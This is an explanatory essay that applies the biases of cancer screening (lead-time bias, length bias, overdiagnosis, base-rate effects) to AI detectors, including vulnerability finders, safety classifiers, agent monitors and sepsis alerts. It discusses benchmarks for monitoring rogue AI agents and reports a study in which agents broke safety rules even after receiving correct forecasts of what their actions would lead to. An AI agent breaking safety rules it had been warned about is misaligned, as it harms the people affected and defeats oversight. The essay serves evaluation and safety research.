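# Lead-time bias, length bias and overdiagnosis in the evaluation of AI systems that detect problems

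## How a detector can be accurate and still prevent nothing

Lead-time bias, length bias and overdiagnosis are errors that arise when people evaluate programmes for finding hidden problems. Epidemiologists worked them out for cancer screening, the routine testing of people who have no symptoms. Each error can make a screening programme seem to save more lives than it does, even when it saves none. Little of the reasoning is specific to cancer, and developers now build many AI systems to detect problems. Some search software for security flaws. Others scan chatbot conversations and block the harmful ones, or monitor AI agents (language models that take actions on their own, such as running code) for misbehaviour. The same errors can arise when people judge these systems by how much they find.

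A detector, such as a mammogram, looks for cases of a problem and flags anything that looks like one. A flag counts as a finding if checking confirms that the case is real. The outcome is the harm that people run the detector to prevent, such as a death from cancer or a break-in.

Finding more problems often reduces harm, but not always. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)*, a patient guide from the US government's cancer research agency, lists among the risks of screening that finding a cancer may not improve a person's health or lengthen their life. This risk applies to correct results, since the guide lists false alarms separately.

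### The course of a case

*Assessment of cancer screening* (Marcus, 2019) divides the course of a cancer into four phases. In Phase A the cancer exists but the test cannot detect it. In Phase B it still causes no symptoms, but it has grown large enough, or sheds enough cells, for the test to detect it. In Phase C symptoms bring it to a doctor's attention, and in Phase D it kills the patient. Phase B is the detectable window, and epidemiologists call the time a case spends in it the sojourn time. *Lead Time Gained by Diagnostic Screening for Breast Cancer* (Hutchison and Shapiro, 1968) puts the average sojourn time for breast cancer at 20 months.

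The window depends on the test as well as the disease. Marcus gives the example of a lung tumour that shows up on a low-dose CT scan but not on an ordinary chest x-ray. On the same day, that tumour is in Phase B for the CT scan and Phase A for the x-ray. A better detector therefore opens the window earlier, but this doesn't change the outcome unless someone uses the extra time.

Screening only moves discovery from Phase C to Phase B, so any benefit depends on treatment. Some tumours respond just as well to treatment after symptoms appear, so those patients would have recovered without screening. Others are already beyond help when the test first detects them, and those patients die at the same age with or without screening. Early detection prolongs a life only when treatment works better in Phase B than it would in Phase C. If a disease has no such cases, a test could detect every tumour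 in Phase B, with no false alarms, and still not reduce deaths.

Marcus acknowledges that early treatment may be easier to bear even when it doesn't prolong life, although the person spends longer as a cancer patient. She also calls the four-phase scheme a gross over-simplification. It assumes that every cancer progresses through all the phases and would kill if untreated, but some cancers stall or shrink, and some people die of something else first.

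The World Health Organization built the same logic into the ten principles of screening it suggested in 1968. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* reports that they require a suitable test, but also a recognisable latent or early stage and an accepted treatment. In other words, there must be time to act on what the test finds and something worth doing in that time.

### Accuracy and the base rate

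Four quantities describe how well a detector sorts cases from everything else. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, and whatever remains is the false positive rate. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of real cases among all the things the detector examines. Positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flags that are right. The first three determine the fourth:

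positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 100 of a million chatbot conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.5% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It flags 95 harmful conversations and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Only about 1.9% of its roughly 5,095 flags are correct, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one.

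*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, expresses how accurate a detector must be as the ratio of its sensitivity to its false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, a true case must be 99 times as likely to be flagged as a non-case for half the flags to be correct. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the required ratio is 9,999. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 190. To reach 9,999 at the same sensitivity, it would have to cut its wrong flags from 5,000 to about 95.

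Marcus gives figures for nearly 1.8 million screening mammograms of American women in their fifties. Sensitivity was 82% and specificity 91%, yet only 7,044 of the 172,159 positive results, about 4%, led to a cancer diagnosis. If a test had 99% sensitivity and specificity, which no cancer screening test has reached, only a third of its positive results would be correct at a typical prevalence of 500 per 100,000. These calculations also count Phase A cancers, which the test cannot detect, as absent, so the 82% is a share of only the tumours that the test could in principle have found.

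Builders of AI monitors have started to do the same arithmetic. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, the best detector had 95.4% sensitivity and a 5.6% false positive rate. Rogue behaviour made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the alerts were right. That 60% depends on the 8.1% as much as on the detector. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, the same detector would be right in fewer than one alert in 500. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) discusses this problem, the base-rate fallacy, by name. It assumes a base rate of 8%, borrowed from the rate of malicious user queries because no closer figure was available. None of the models it tested met what it calls a lenient standard, which was to miss no more than a quarter of the bad cases and be right in at least 70% of flags.

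A detector with a low predictive value can still be useful, because screening is a sorting step. A positive mammogram leads to more tests, which rule out most of the false alarms. If reviewers did the same with the 5,095 flagged conversations, and did it perfectly, they would find the 95 that were harmful in the sense that the classifier's designers had in mind. They still wouldn't know how many of the 95 would have led to anybody getting hurt, or whether blocking them prevented it, since a determined user can ask elsewhere. Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value all compare flags with cases and, as Marcus puts it for cancer, carry no information about deaths.

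### Survival and mortality

To learn about deaths, one has to follow people. There are two common ways to keep score, and they sound like the same thing.

Survival is the proportion of diagnosed patients who are still alive some time after diagnosis, usually five years. Mortality is the proportion of everyone offered screening, sick or well, who die of the disease. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Screening tests*, stress this difference in who gets counted because the detector itself affects survival, by changing both when patients are diagnosed and who is counted as a patient. Either change can raise survival without anyone living longer. For mortality, the group is fixed before anyone is tested, and a death counts the same whenever the disease was diagnosed. Newman and Kohn advise readers to be immediately suspicious of any screening study that reports its benefit as survival.

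Mortality is a more reliable measure of whether a test saves lives than survival, but it tends to give unimpressive numbers. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* describes a large randomised trial in heavy smokers, in which 1.7% of those who had chest x-rays died of lung cancer over about seven years, against 1.3% of those who had CT scans. That difference of four deaths per thousand people is a real success. Survival figures can look far more dramatic, and they mislead many doctors. In a survey of 412 American physicians that the Institute recounts, 76% took better five-year survival as proof that a test saves lives, almost as many as the 81% who accepted lower mortality as proof. About half thought that finding more cancers was proof by itself. The physicians were three times as likely to recommend a test based on survival data as one based on mortality data.

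Four errors account for most of the gap between a programme that looks good and one that does good:

- Lead-time bias counts an earlier start of the clock as if it were a better outcome.
- Length bias comes from the fact that a detector catches more of the cases with long detectable windows, which tend to be the milder ones.
- Overdiagnosis is a correct finding of a case that would never have caused harm if left alone, whereas a false positive is a flag where there is no case at all.
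- A misleading surrogate endpoint is a quicker or cheaper measure, such as the share of cancers found at an early stage, that improves while the outcome does not.

According to *Methodologic Issues in the Evaluation of Early Detection Programs* in Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine (2003), counting deaths across the whole population removes the first three biases, provided that invitations to screening are assigned at random. Otherwise, the volunteers may simply be healthier people. A randomized trial compares everyone invited, including those who ignore the invitation, with everyone not invited.

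None of this was standard thinking when mass screening began. According to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, medical associations recommended it from the 1930s to the 1950s more on intuition than on evidence. Researchers put the doubts into mathematical terms at the end of the 1960s, in work on a breast screening trial in New York. Hutchison and Shapiro used the trial's early results to estimate the 20-month window, and calculated that a single screening would bring diagnosis forward by an average of ten months or more. That time is added to the survival figures even if treatment has no effect.

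A year later the statisticians Marvin Zelen and Manning Feinleib published a general theory of screening. Hanley, Liu and Saarela (2016), in *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions Produced by One/Several Rounds*, reproduce its first page, where Zelen and Feinleib wrote that, with only a few exceptions, there was no unambiguous evidence that early detection of a chronic disease significantly improved its prognosis. Even for cervical cancer the benefit was open to question, since survival had been rising before the Pap smear came into wide use. Feinleib and Zelen also published *Some Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Screening Programs* in 1969. By 1973 the international cancer union was drawing the distinction too. Its summary by Boyes, Knowelden and Phillips (1973), in *The Evaluation of Cancer Control Measures*, treats a test's accuracy and its application to the general population as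 separate stages of assessment.

The sceptics objected to the evidence for screening, but screening itself sometimes proved effective. The New York trial later showed fewer breast cancer deaths among the women it screened. Some trials are still judged by how many cancers they detect. *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* (Cirillo, 2024) criticises a £150 million trial in England of a blood test for many cancers, whose success criteria reportedly include a 75% increase in the number of cancers detected.

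### Three kinds of AI detector

AI researchers have borrowed the arithmetic of base rates from medicine. There seems to be no founding text that applies the rest of the medical screening scheme to AI detectors, so doing so is an analogy, and it may suit some detectors better than others. Three kinds of detector matter most. A vulnerability finder searches software for flaws an attacker could use. A safety classifier checks an AI system's incoming requests or its answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. A monitor watches users or AI agents in operation and raises alerts.

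| Detector | Case | Action taken | Outcome to prevent | Population covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability finder | A flaw that an attacker could use | Developers write a patch and users install it | Break-ins | Every system that runs the software |
| Safety classifier | A harmful request or answer | The system blocks it | Injury to the user or to other people | Everyone who uses the AI system, and anyone they could harm |
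| Monitor | A user or agent engaged in misuse or sabotage | Staff investigate, stop the agent or close the account | Theft, damage or other loss from those acts | All users and agents in operation, and those whom their acts affect |

The detectable window differs in each row. A software flaw can be detectable for years, from the release of the code until someone exploits or reports it. For a classifier, the window may last only the seconds between a request and its answer. AI detectors also look more useful than cancer screening because a tumour usually causes symptoms before it kills, while the first symptom of a software flaw may be the break-in itself, which is the harm the detector is meant to prevent.

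Benchmarks for these systems mostly use the accuracy measures on the left side of the table. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) scores a classifier on the share of attacks it misses and the share of benign requests it lets through. *TRACE* (2026) uses false positive and false negative rates. These are equivalent to sensitivity and specificity, and they are good measures of how well a detector sorts cases. Cancer medicine uses them too. Marcus notes that digital mammography replaced film on the basis of such measures, after trials had already shown that film mammography reduced deaths. Similarly, beating an old AI detector on a benchmark is evidence that a new one prevents harm only if someone has shown that the old one did.

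One experiment did test whether warnings lead to safer actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave AI agents forecasts of what their next action would lead to, including any safety rule it might break. The agents worked on office-style computer tasks and simulated household chores. When the forecast was only advice, the safety score on the computer tasks fell for two of four models and rose for the other two, and each change was less than four points on a 100-point scale. The agents changed their planned action in 88% to 95% of the cases counted, but safety improved in at most 20% of cases in a separate count.

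Giving the forecast a veto worked better on the computer tasks, where it raised all four safety scores. It also used about six times as much text processing as running without a forecast. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gained ten points in safety but lost eight in task completion. On the household chores, the same model completed fewer tasks safely with the veto than without it.

Some of this happened because the forecasts missed many risks. But Zhao and colleagues also checked forecasts in a sandbox before passing them to the agent, so that it received a correct prediction about the action it was considering. In some of those runs, the agent still broke a safety rule later.

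## Lead time: when earlier detection changes only the clock

Lead time is how much earlier a detector finds a case than it would otherwise have been found. For a tumour, it runs from the scan that finds it to the day symptoms would have sent the patient to a doctor. It can't be longer than the detectable window, and it is usually shorter, because few people have a scan on the first day their tumour becomes visible. Once treatment has begun, nobody can observe when symptoms would have appeared without it, so researchers have to estimate lead time.

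Lead-time bias is the mistake of counting this earlier start as a better outcome. The National Cancer Institute illustrates it with a man who develops a cough, learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies at 70. Five-year survival for a group of patients like him is 0%. If screening finds the cancer at 60 and he still dies at 70, five-year survival for the group is 100%, although nobody has lived a day longer. The last two rows of this table add two other ways his story could go:

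| Course of events | Age at diagnosis | Age at death | Years survived after diagnosis | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms lead to diagnosis | 67 | 70 | 3 | 0% |
| Screening has no effect on death | 60 | 70 | 10 | 100% |
| Screening adds a year of life | 60 | 71 | 11 | 100% |
| Surgery after screening kills him early | 60 | 66 | 6 | 100% |

Five-year survival is 100% in all three screening rows, including the one where the surgery killed him. The number of years survived does vary, but it mixes two quantities:

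extra survival after diagnosis = lead time + change in age at death

If screening adds a year to the patient's life, his measured survival rises by eight years, of which seven are lead time. If the surgery kills him four years early, his measured survival still rises by three years, because the lead time is longer than the life he lost. *Lead time bias*, an entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference on research errors, points out that the bias also arises when screening works. Survival figures will make any programme that brings diagnosis forward look better than it is.

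Doctors can find this hard to accept, because they see the longer survival for themselves. The biostatistician Donald Berry told the National Cancer Institute about a brilliant oncologist who remembered breast cancer patients dying within five years. Since mammography was introduced, his patients were still seeing him after fifteen years with no recurrence, and he thought it obvious that screening had helped enormously. Berry replied that lead time could completely explain the difference.

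Published research has the same problem. Catalog of Bias describes a study of American women aged 80 or older with breast cancer. Five-year survival was 82% for those who had skipped mammograms, 88% for those who had them irregularly and 94% for those who had them regularly. The researchers acknowledged that healthier women are more likely to attend screening. But Berry and others objected that the study had not allowed for lead time, which lengthens measured survival for every woman whose tumour a mammogram finds.

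In a randomised trial, researchers can correct survival figures simply by measuring everyone's survival from the day of randomisation. Without a trial, they can estimate each patient's lead time and subtract it, but the correction is only as accurate as the estimate. When Duffy and colleagues did this for a Swedish study of breast screening, the survival curve was lower than before.

### The Mayo Lung Project

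The Mayo Lung Project was a randomised trial of lung cancer screening in which survival and mortality gave opposite impressions of the programme. *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project* (Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues, 2000) reports that between 1971 and 1976 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota tested 10,933 male outpatients who smoked, and excluded the 91 found to have lung cancer already. It then randomly assigned 9,211 of the rest to two groups. It offered 4,618 men a free chest x-ray and a sputum test, which looks for cancer cells in coughed-up mucus, every four months for six years. The other 4,593 received the clinic's usual advice to have both tests once a year.

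By July 1983, doctors had diagnosed lung cancer in 206 men in the screened group and 160 in the usual-care group. Five-year survival from lung cancer was 35% in the screened group and 19% in the other, but the death rates were nearly equal, at 3.2 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years with screening and 3.0 without it. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.) A clinician who saw only the survival percentages would probably have recommended the programme. Taylor (1981) had already described the interim results as puzzling. At that point doctors had found 98 cancers in the screened group, where 39 men had died, and 64 in the other, where 41 had died.

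Supporters of screening argued that the trial had ended too soon, an average of three years after the last test. Marcus and colleagues therefore searched national death records through the end of 1996, which extended the median follow-up to 20.5 years. By then lung cancer had killed 337 men in the screened group and 303 in the usual-care group, which is 4.4 and 3.9 deaths per 1,000 person-years. The death rate was higher in the screened group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

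The two measures give different results because they divide by different numbers. Among the men diagnosed before July 1983, lung cancer eventually killed 133 of 206 in the screened group (65%) and 119 of 160 in the usual-care group (74%). Screening had added 46 patients to the count, most of whom did not die of lung cancer, so the share who died of it was lower in the screened group even though the number of deaths was higher.

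Marcus and colleagues think this difference is mostly not due to lead time. When they counted survival from randomisation instead of diagnosis, which removes lead time, the screened patients still did better. The screened group didn't seem to get better treatment either, since surgeons removed about 80% of early-stage tumours in both groups. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was overdiagnosis, meaning that many of the extra cancers would never have come to light without screening. If screening had only found these cancers earlier, the number of diagnoses in the usual-care group should have caught up as its hidden tumours grew. The researchers couldn't check this because their follow-up covered deaths but not new diagnoses.

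Shi, Tian and colleagues (2011) disagree. In *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, they simulated the trial on a computer to test several explanations for its results. Adding tumours that never progress barely improved the match with the real results. Giving the screened men a higher risk of cancer from the start improved it most. On that account, screening might have saved lives, but the trial didn't show it because chance had put higher-risk men in the screened group. There is little direct evidence of such an imbalance, though. The screened men smoked about half a cigarette more per day, and adjusting for four known risk factors had not changed the trial's result.

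The trial also had limits that reanalysis can't fix. On a questionnaire near the end of the trial, 72% of the usual-care men reported having had a chest x-ray between 1972 and 1984, so the trial compared frequent testing with occasional testing. The long follow-up was compatible with anything from a 5% fall in lung cancer deaths to a 30% rise, so screening may have had a small benefit, but not one that matches the jump in survival. A later, much larger American trial also found no fall in lung cancer deaths from yearly chest x-rays after 13 years, according to *Advances in lung cancer screening and early detection*.

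### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals already use AI detectors to gain time for treatment. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of surviving it. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical-records company Epic Systems, calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 20 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high.

The lead time of a sepsis alert depends on which event it is measured against. A patient officially has sepsis once they meet a set of formal criteria, but a doctor may suspect it and order tests hours before that. An alert that arrives between the two counts as early by the official definition, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

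In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this matters. They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and each time excluded more of its later predictions. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sepsis patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

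| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues use "acted" to mean that someone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis stays, such an order came before the formal criteria were met. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent early detection probably came from the doctors' own suspicions. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage and don't use the term lead-time bias, but the two errors are closely related because both credit a detector with time that it didn't give anybody.

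Their test may slightly underrate the model. A doctor who orders a lactate test might still be undecided, and an alert could settle the decision. The model also has less data early in a stay, and the score of a simpler model that did not use doctors' orders fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the same model with scores from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson said that organisations using different workflows had published positive effects on patients.

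Epic released a second version in 2022, and it does much better on this test. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and excluding predictions made after clinicians had acted lowered that range only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. Most alerts were still wrong. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis.

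Staff in that study could see the alerts, which might have changed when they ordered tests. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Boston area. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUROC was 0.89. This didn't fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate test. The new version therefore seems to be ahead of the doctors, but how far ahead depends on which order counts as the first sign that they suspected sepsis.

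The labels in both studies have a limitation. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as a sepsis case only if someone eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. This excludes patients whose sepsis everyone missed, who might gain the most from an alert. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) show how far records can lag behind illness, using a British research project that tested volunteers' blood on enrolment, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Of the people whose records first showed diabetes during the following year, 48% already had blood sugar in the diabetic range when they enrolled. A model that "predicted" those diagnoses would have been detecting existing disease.

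A few hours could matter. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4% rise in mortality. But multiplying the lead time by 4% would assume that staff act on the alert and that the patients it helps are typical ones. Trials can test the whole chain instead:

- In an emergency department trial with 598 sepsis patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, 24.1 against 22.5.
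- In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell by only four minutes.
- In five Saudi hospitals, an alert based on a simple scoring rule, with no AI, reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days.

The first two come from a review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), and the third from Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). Other results are mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) lists one randomised study in which machine-learning monitoring reduced deaths and another study with no material effect. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a pooled analysis of 18 studies,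 associates alerts with a 19% lower risk of death.

On balance, sepsis alerts can save lives, even when they use a simple model. It is still unknown whether the second Epic model saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

### The race between fix and exploitation

Lead time applies to software by analogy. Whether a vulnerability finder made any difference depends on three dates: when the fix is in place because of the finder, the later date when it would have been in place without the finder, and when attackers would first have used the flaw.

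Finding a vulnerability earlier changes the outcome only if attackers would have exploited it after the new fix date but before the date it would otherwise have been fixed. If they would have exploited it before the new fix, the finding came too late, as when a scan detects a tumour that is already incurable. If they would have exploited it only after the original fix date, or never, users would have been safe without the earlier finding.

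Suppose that attackers start exploiting unfixed flaws at a rate of 1% a year, and that a finder gets every flaw fixed at year 0.5 instead of year 3, a gain of 2.5 years. Out of 100 flaws, attackers would have exploited about 3 before the old fix date, and they still exploit about 0.5 before the new one, so the finder prevents about 2.5 exploitations. For the other 97 or so flaws, the earlier fix makes no difference.

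For a constant exploitation rate h (epidemiologists would call it a hazard), the share of exploitations averted is:

share averted = e^(−h × new fix date) − e^(−h × old fix date)

The first term is the share of flaws that attackers have not exploited by the new fix date. The second is the share they would not have exploited by the old one. The table holds both dates fixed and varies only the attackers' speed. All figures are per 100 flaws.

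| Exploitation rate per year | Exploited before the new fix | Averted by the earlier fix | Safe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 97.0 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 35.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 29.5 | 58.2 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The lead time is 2.5 years in every row, yet the number of exploitations averted ranges from fewer than one to 58. When attackers are slow, there is little harm to prevent. When they are very fast (at a rate of 10 a year, they take about five weeks on average), they exploit the flaw before a fix that takes six months, so the 2.5-year lead averts almost nothing. A real rate wouldn't be constant, since attackers prefer some flaws to others, but the fix would still have to come before the attack.

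This calculation uses the dates when users have the fix, not when the finder reports the flaw. Counting from the report date repeats the mistake of counting survival from diagnosis. If the report sits in a queue until year 3, the finder has 2.5 years of lead time but has prevented no harm. The same is true if the developers publish a patch promptly and nobody installs it.

### Would attackers have found it too?

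Attackers can't exploit a flaw until they know about it. Eric Rescorla, a computer security engineer, built an argument on this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If a researcher finds a flaw that no attacker would ever have found, there was no harm to prevent. There are still costs, such as the work of writing and installing the patch, and any attacks that the announcement itself prompts. Finding the flaw is worthwhile only if

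chance that attackers would have found it × harm if they had > cost of finding and disclosing it

If attackers who find a flaw first do ten times as much damage as an orderly disclosure does, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw first is above 10%.

Rescorla suspected that two people searching independently would seldom find the same flaw, as would be the case if software contains a great many. He also considered whether hunting for flaws could still help by reducing the total number left for attackers to find, but he saw no clear evidence in records of published vulnerabilities that the supply was running down.

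The weak point is the assumption that people search independently. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and everyone tends to find the easy ones. Two 2017 studies estimated how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined over 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software and estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered within a year.

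The estimates come from different groups of flaws, which probably explains part of the gap. People who stockpile exploits have reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to notice, whereas many people search a popular browser for flaws at once. If these yearly rates stayed constant, outsiders would find about 13 of 100 flaws between year 0.5 and year 3 at RAND's rate, and 31 to 38 at the higher one. That is enough to weaken Rescorla's argument but not to defeat it. The outsiders in these data had mostly reported what they found, so both estimates measure how often people repeat a discovery rather than how often attackers use one, and they leave out attackers who keep quiet about a flaw.

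Both estimates also date from before people used language models to search for flaws. Two people who run similar models on the same code are hardly searching independently. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues this from experience in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He thinks language models are now as good as almost any security researcher. Both attackers and maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) can run these models, and he writes that they "find more or less the same bugs for everyone". He concedes that not everyone has the best models yet, but expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months.

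This is one practitioner's opinion, and he gives no rediscovery rate. If he is right, the chance of rediscovery in Rescorla's inequality is now high for any flaw that current models can find. Rescorla's argument against looking for such flaws then mostly fails, though it could still hold for flaws the models can't find. A high chance of rediscovery also doesn't mean a high rate of exploitation. Valsorda says that the hard part is now working out which of a model's reports are real, and that attackers probably face the same problem.

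He concludes that the job is now triage, fast repair and prevention. Anil Madhavapeddy reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in an article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He argues that developers need to release patches faster because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In terms of the table above, both expect attackers to speed up, and if they do, a fix that takes half a year may come too late.

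### Who gets the credit

Both attackers and other defenders might rediscover a flaw, and this affects what its finder can claim. Fixing the flaw prevents more harm when attackers are likely to find it, but less when other defenders are, because they would have had it fixed anyway and the finder only gets it fixed sooner by a smaller margin.

In the table row with an exploitation rate of 0.2, fixing 100 flaws in year 0.5 instead of year 3 averts about 36 exploitations. Suppose a second team with a similar AI tool would have had every flaw fixed two months after the first team did. The fixes are just as worth making, because they still avert about 36 exploitations compared with waiting until year 3. But the second team would have averted about 33 of those without the first, so the first team's own contribution is about 3.

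If ten teams found the same 100 flaws and each measured its benefit against a fix in year 3, together they would claim to have averted about 356 exploitations, even though attackers would have exploited only about 45 of the flaws by then. Each team's calculation would be correct if the other nine teams didn't exist.

The usual-care group in the Mayo trial raised a similar difficulty, since many of those men were having x-rays anyway. In 2026, the right comparison for an AI vulnerability finder is often what other people, including the maintainers, find with their own AI tools. Valsorda thinks an outside report may now add little for this reason. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suspended their vulnerability reporting channels for a month, he at first thought they had gone too far. He later admitted he had no argument that handling such reports was the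 best use of a maintainer's time.

Duplicate reports offer one way to estimate how much time a finder gained. If a second person reports the same flaw three weeks after the first, the first report was about three weeks early. After a prompt fix, though, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so nobody learns when the next report would have come. Slow maintainers therefore collect better data on lead time than fast ones, but they leave their users exposed to the flaw for longer.

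## Length bias: which cases get caught and which are missed

A detector has more chances to find a case that stays detectable for a year than one that stays detectable for only a month. Its findings therefore include too many slow cases and too few fast ones, which is called length bias. Berry (2008), in *The screening mammography paradox*, compares it to taking a potato chip from a newly opened bag, where you are more likely to pick a big one. He thinks length bias matters more than lead-time bias, at least in breast cancer, and is harder to understand.

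### A worked example

Suppose a disease has a fast form and a slow form, and each starts 100 times a year in some population. Fast cases are detectable for 30 days before symptoms appear, and slow cases for 300 days. The number of detectable cases on any given day is the number that start per day multiplied by the number of days each stays detectable. *A note on the catch-up time method*, a paper on prostate cancer screening, describes this link between prevalence, incidence and average sojourn time as long known. In this example, there are about 8 detectable fast cases (100 × 30/365) and about 82 slow ones (100 × 300/365). A perfect scan of everyone on that day finds all 90, and 91% of them are slow, even though only half of the cases that start each year are slow.

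In general, if T is the length of a case's detectable window, the chance that a single scan catches the case is proportional to T. Writing E for the average over all cases, this gives

average window among the cases found = E[T²] / E[T] = E[T] + variance of T / E[T]

In the example, E[T] is 165 days and E[T²] is 45,450, so the average window among the cases found is about 275 days. The last term shows that the bias comes from variation in the windows, so there would be no length bias if every case had the same window.

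Length bias also increases lead time. A scan on a random day finds a case halfway through its window on average, so the average lead time here is about 138 days, which is half of 275 rather than half of 165. This effect would explain why Hutchison and Shapiro, who put the average window for breast cancer at 20 months, estimated an average lead time of ten months "or more". The average would be exactly ten months only if every tumour had the same window.

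Now suppose that the disease kills 60% of people with the fast form and 10% of people with the slow form, that treatment makes no difference, and that everyone has a scan once a year.

| Cases in one year | Fast | Slow | Total | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 100 | 200 | 35% |
| Found by the yearly scan | 8 | 82 | 90 | 15% |
| Come to light between scans | 92 | 18 | 110 | 52% |

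The death rate among people whose disease the scan found is less than a third of the rate among the others, although the scan saved nobody. Subtracting lead time wouldn't remove this misleading difference, because the two groups mostly have different forms of the disease. Comparing all 200 cases with 200 cases in an unscreened population would show that the scan didn't reduce deaths, since 35% die in both.

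More frequent scans reduce the bias. In this example, a scan every 30 days would catch every case. AI detectors can often run far more frequently. A vulnerability finder can check every change to a program, and a safety classifier can check every message. But some cases are easier to recognise than others however frequently the detector runs, and this can skew the findings in the same way.

### Are the slow cases milder?

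Length bias makes a cancer test look good because the test is more likely to catch slow-growing tumours, which tend to be less deadly. Berry explains that aggressive tumours have shorter windows for detection because they grow faster. Even tumours that look identical to a pathologist can grow at different speeds, so comparing patients at the same stage doesn't remove the bias. The extreme case is overdiagnosis, where the test detects a tumour that grows so slowly it would never have killed the patient.

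Berry had trouble explaining this to reporters. He had found that breast cancers detected by screening have a better outlook than other breast cancers with similar characteristics, and most reporters took this to mean that screening works. After a long discussion with him, one wrote an article headlined "Mammograms Boost Survival Odds". The point that screening often finds slower-growing tumours appeared in a subtitle in much smaller letters.

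The same problem can affect forecasts of what a new test will achieve. Mandrik, Whyte and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the impact of Multi Cancer Early Detection tests*, reviewed models of blood tests that look for many cancers at once. Four of the five models, all funded by the maker of one such test, assume that tumours of the same type have the same expected sojourn time, so they leave out the possibility that the test mostly catches the slow-growing tumours of each type. One of the four also includes a scenario with some very fast-growing cancers, and Mandrik and colleagues take such scenarios as a sign that variation within a cancer type could matter a great deal.

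Software flaws don't grow as tumors do, but attackers could still create a link between how harmful a flaw is and how soon it is fixed. If attackers quickly exploit the most useful flaws and developers then fix them, the flaws left in a twenty-year-old program are disproportionately ones that attackers never found or never wanted. An AI tool's first scan of that program would then have a length bias much like that of a mammogram. But a flaw may have survived only because it is hard to spot, and it could still do great damage. An attacker who exploits a flaw secretly also has a strong reason to keep it open.

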